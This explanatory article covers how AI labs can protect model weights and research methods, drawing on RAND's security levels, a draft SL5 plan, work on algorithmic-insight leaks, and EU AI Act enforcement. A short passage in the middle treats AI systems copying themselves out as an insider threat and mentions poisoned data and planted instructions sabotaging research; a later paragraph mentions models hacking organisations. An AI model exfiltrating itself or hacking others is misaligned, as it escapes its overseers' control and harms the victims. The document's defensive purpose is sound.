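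Laboratories need to plan the security of their buildings first because physical protections are hard to add later. The rooms need continuous walls, floors and ceilings that block radio signals, because attackers can recover information from the signals that electronic equipment gives off. Racks holding the most sensitive machines need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. Staff would enter through double doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person.

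Secure chips also take years to develop. Manufacturers have to build security features into a chip's design before production starts, so laboratories need to state their requirements early. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection still depends on a separate processor, and Nvidia does not promise protection against physical attacks such as TEE.fail. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can block access to their memory even when an intruder controls the rest of the server.

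The third slow task is vetting staff. The draft proposes five levels of trust, with checks that range from basic screening to interviews with the employee and references. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against such attackers without government help.

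Data entering the network is a separate problem, because a poisoned training file or planted instruction could sabotage research from inside. The draft says laboratories should hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, but that no current detector is good enough against sophisticated attackers. Tests of AI firewalls are consistent with this.

Thiergart and colleagues also worry about AI systems that try to copy themselves out, which they treat as a kind of insider threat. They expect many defences against spies to help, since a cap on outgoing data slows copying whether a person or an AI starts it. This first version has no controls designed specifically to stop AI systems from copying themselves out.

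### Could any of this stop a leading state?

In 2024, RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It also thought that products then on sale could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of its experts thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

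Past thefts of other secrets support some of this pessimism. US intelligence agencies have lost some of their hacking tools despite vetted staff and large security budgets. But the public hears about successful thefts and rarely about failed attempts, so these cases are weak evidence of how often strong protection works. A control can also be worthwhile if it forces an attacker to recruit an insider or enter a building, because fewer states can do that and each attempt carries a greater risk of exposure.

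Isolation also conflicts with selling a model's answers, because the support company's gateway couldn't reach a model on a network with no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they have in mind a laboratory whose models do much of its own research and are worth more inside the company than on sale. For public services, RAND recommends developing hardware that would hold the weights and run the model without ever releasing the weights, much as existing security modules use cryptographic keys without revealing them. *AI Security Priorities* proposes something similar.

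The other objection is that research would slow down. Under the SL5 draft, nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave. A researcher who now tries 20 small changes in a day would have to wait for each one to pass tests and be signed before running it on the weights. The draft reduces these delays by letting experiments run in confined areas outside the enclave, but work on the weights themselves would still be slower.

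Training across several sites might become impossible. The sites normally exchange large updates over the network during training, and the draft would require couriers to use encrypted disks for any transfer above the enclave's cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange updates once a day, but nobody has shown that this would train a leading model efficiently.

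A laboratory that accepts these delays when its rivals do not may fall behind, so it has a reason to wait until the danger is obvious. By then, it would be too late to start designing chips and buildings. The task force's plan partly avoids this problem, since a laboratory can pay for the slow preparations now without changing how its researchers work until it activates SL5. The laboratory would still have to recognise the right moment for activation at least six months ahead.

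### Research secrets that fit in a conversation

If weights are well protected, spies may turn to stealing the methods behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods, which include new training techniques and design ideas. It cites evidence that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival that obtained a year's worth of methods could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power.

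An egress limit is almost useless for protecting research methods. A one-megabyte document leaves in eight seconds at 1 megabit per second, and a researcher can explain the main idea in conversation. Methods also appear in code, chat messages and meeting notes on many people's computers. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

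Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which insights can leak. The people they consulted thought that even weak attackers could exploit human routes, including careless remarks at conferences. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know a whole method. One team might know only how a laboratory selects its training data, and another only how it adjusts the weights.

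Keeping methods secret can harm research more directly than protecting a file of weights does, because researchers often improve one part of a system after hearing how another part works. At the lower security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend ordinary good practice, such as restricting access to documents. At the highest levels, a laboratory might have to limit its researchers' travel and conversations. A laboratory can choose different levels for weights and methods, but securing the methods requires some protection for the weights too, because a stolen model can reveal how its developer built it.

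### What European law requires

Most of these frameworks are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act places a legal duty on developers of the most capable models. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, its stricter duties apply to models that pose systemic risks, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must notify the European Commission and ensure the models are safe and secure. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

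The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

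The Commission soon used its power to ask questions. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. But Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes the copyright questions sent to more than 30 companies as separate from the security requests, so fewer companies may have been asked about security.

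The requests followed incidents in which AI models had hacked other organisations. They don't show that the Commission had found any laboratory's weights poorly protected, but they may still help customers. Nemko advises businesses that build on another company's model to check what security information their supplier provides. The support company could ask its provider who can copy the weights and whether outsiders have tested the controls.

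### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls can keep weights secret once a developer has published them, as Moonshot has done with Kimi K2.5. RAND leaves such models out of its framework because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. Users of an open model still need hashes and signatures to check that nobody has altered their copy.

Publishing a model's weights is as irreversible as having them stolen. If a developer later finds that an open model is good at breaking into networks, the developer can release a safer version but can't delete the copies people already have. RAND therefore recommends that developers decide before release whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.
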